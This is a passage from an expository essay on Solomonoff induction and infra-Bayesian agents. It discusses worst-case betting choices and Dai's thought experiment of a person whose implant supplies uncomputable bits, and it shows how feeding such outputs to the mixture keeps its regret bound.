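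An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this problem by recording, for each measure, what its plan would have earned if the observation had gone the other way. Buying the ticket in both cases has an expected gain of 10 cents under every measure in the set, while buying in only one case has a worst-case expected loss of 20 cents, so an agent that includes this record sticks to buying.

An agent of this kind doesn't quite fit the five-step recipe for turning a hypothesis into a program, because step 4 requires a single probability for each outcome. If the agent must give one and is scored by log loss, it can choose the probability with the smallest worst-case loss, which is 1/2 for an open bit. A program can make the same choice here, and the regret bound then applies as usual. But no single probability explains why the agent turned down both 40-cent tickets, since at least one of the two possible values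 of the bit must have a probability of 1/2 or more. Comparing the agent's choices with those of a Solomonoff inductor therefore requires comparing whole strategies, as in the guessing game.

### A person with an uncomputable device

In 2009, Dai proposed an extended agent made up of a person and an uncomputable device, which raises the question of where an agent ends. Dai noted that a Bayesian isn't supposed to change its prior but can build equipment.

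King would count the device as part of the environment, so nobody's prior needs to change. King thought uncomputable intuitions were unlikely but possible, and would treat them the same way.

Suppose an implant gives someone each bit of Chaitin's constant just before a signal delivers it. After 10,000 bits, the person has lost nothing, while M, which receives only the signal, has lost 10,000 bits, up to an additive constant. Now let M's programs take the implant's output as input before each bit, just as they can take an agent's actions. If the program that copies this input has a weight of $2^{-50}$, M loses at most 50 bits in total, however long the signal lasts. The regret bound alone proves that King is right about this case, because M no longer has to predict the implant.

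If an implant were so entangled with a person's neurons that nobody could isolate its output, it would be enough to give M the person's forecast before each bit. The program that repeats the forecast is short, so M never falls more than a few dozen bits behind the person. This works for any forecaster, so it also answers a reader who objected that, in a world with uncomputable physics, we couldn't be sure that human reasoning was computable. We wouldn't need to be sure, as long as M is given the forecasts.

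But an inductor that repeats someone else's forecasts has hardly matched that person's understanding, and if the person keeps the forecasts private, M's regret grows without limit. With a halting oracle, the person could compute M's predictions to any precision and so foresee what the lamp will do next. Dai's extended agent can therefore beat M, but it is not computable, so it is not a counterexample to the claim about computable agents. The fair comparison for an agent with a halting oracle is $M_1$, the mixture over programs that also have one.
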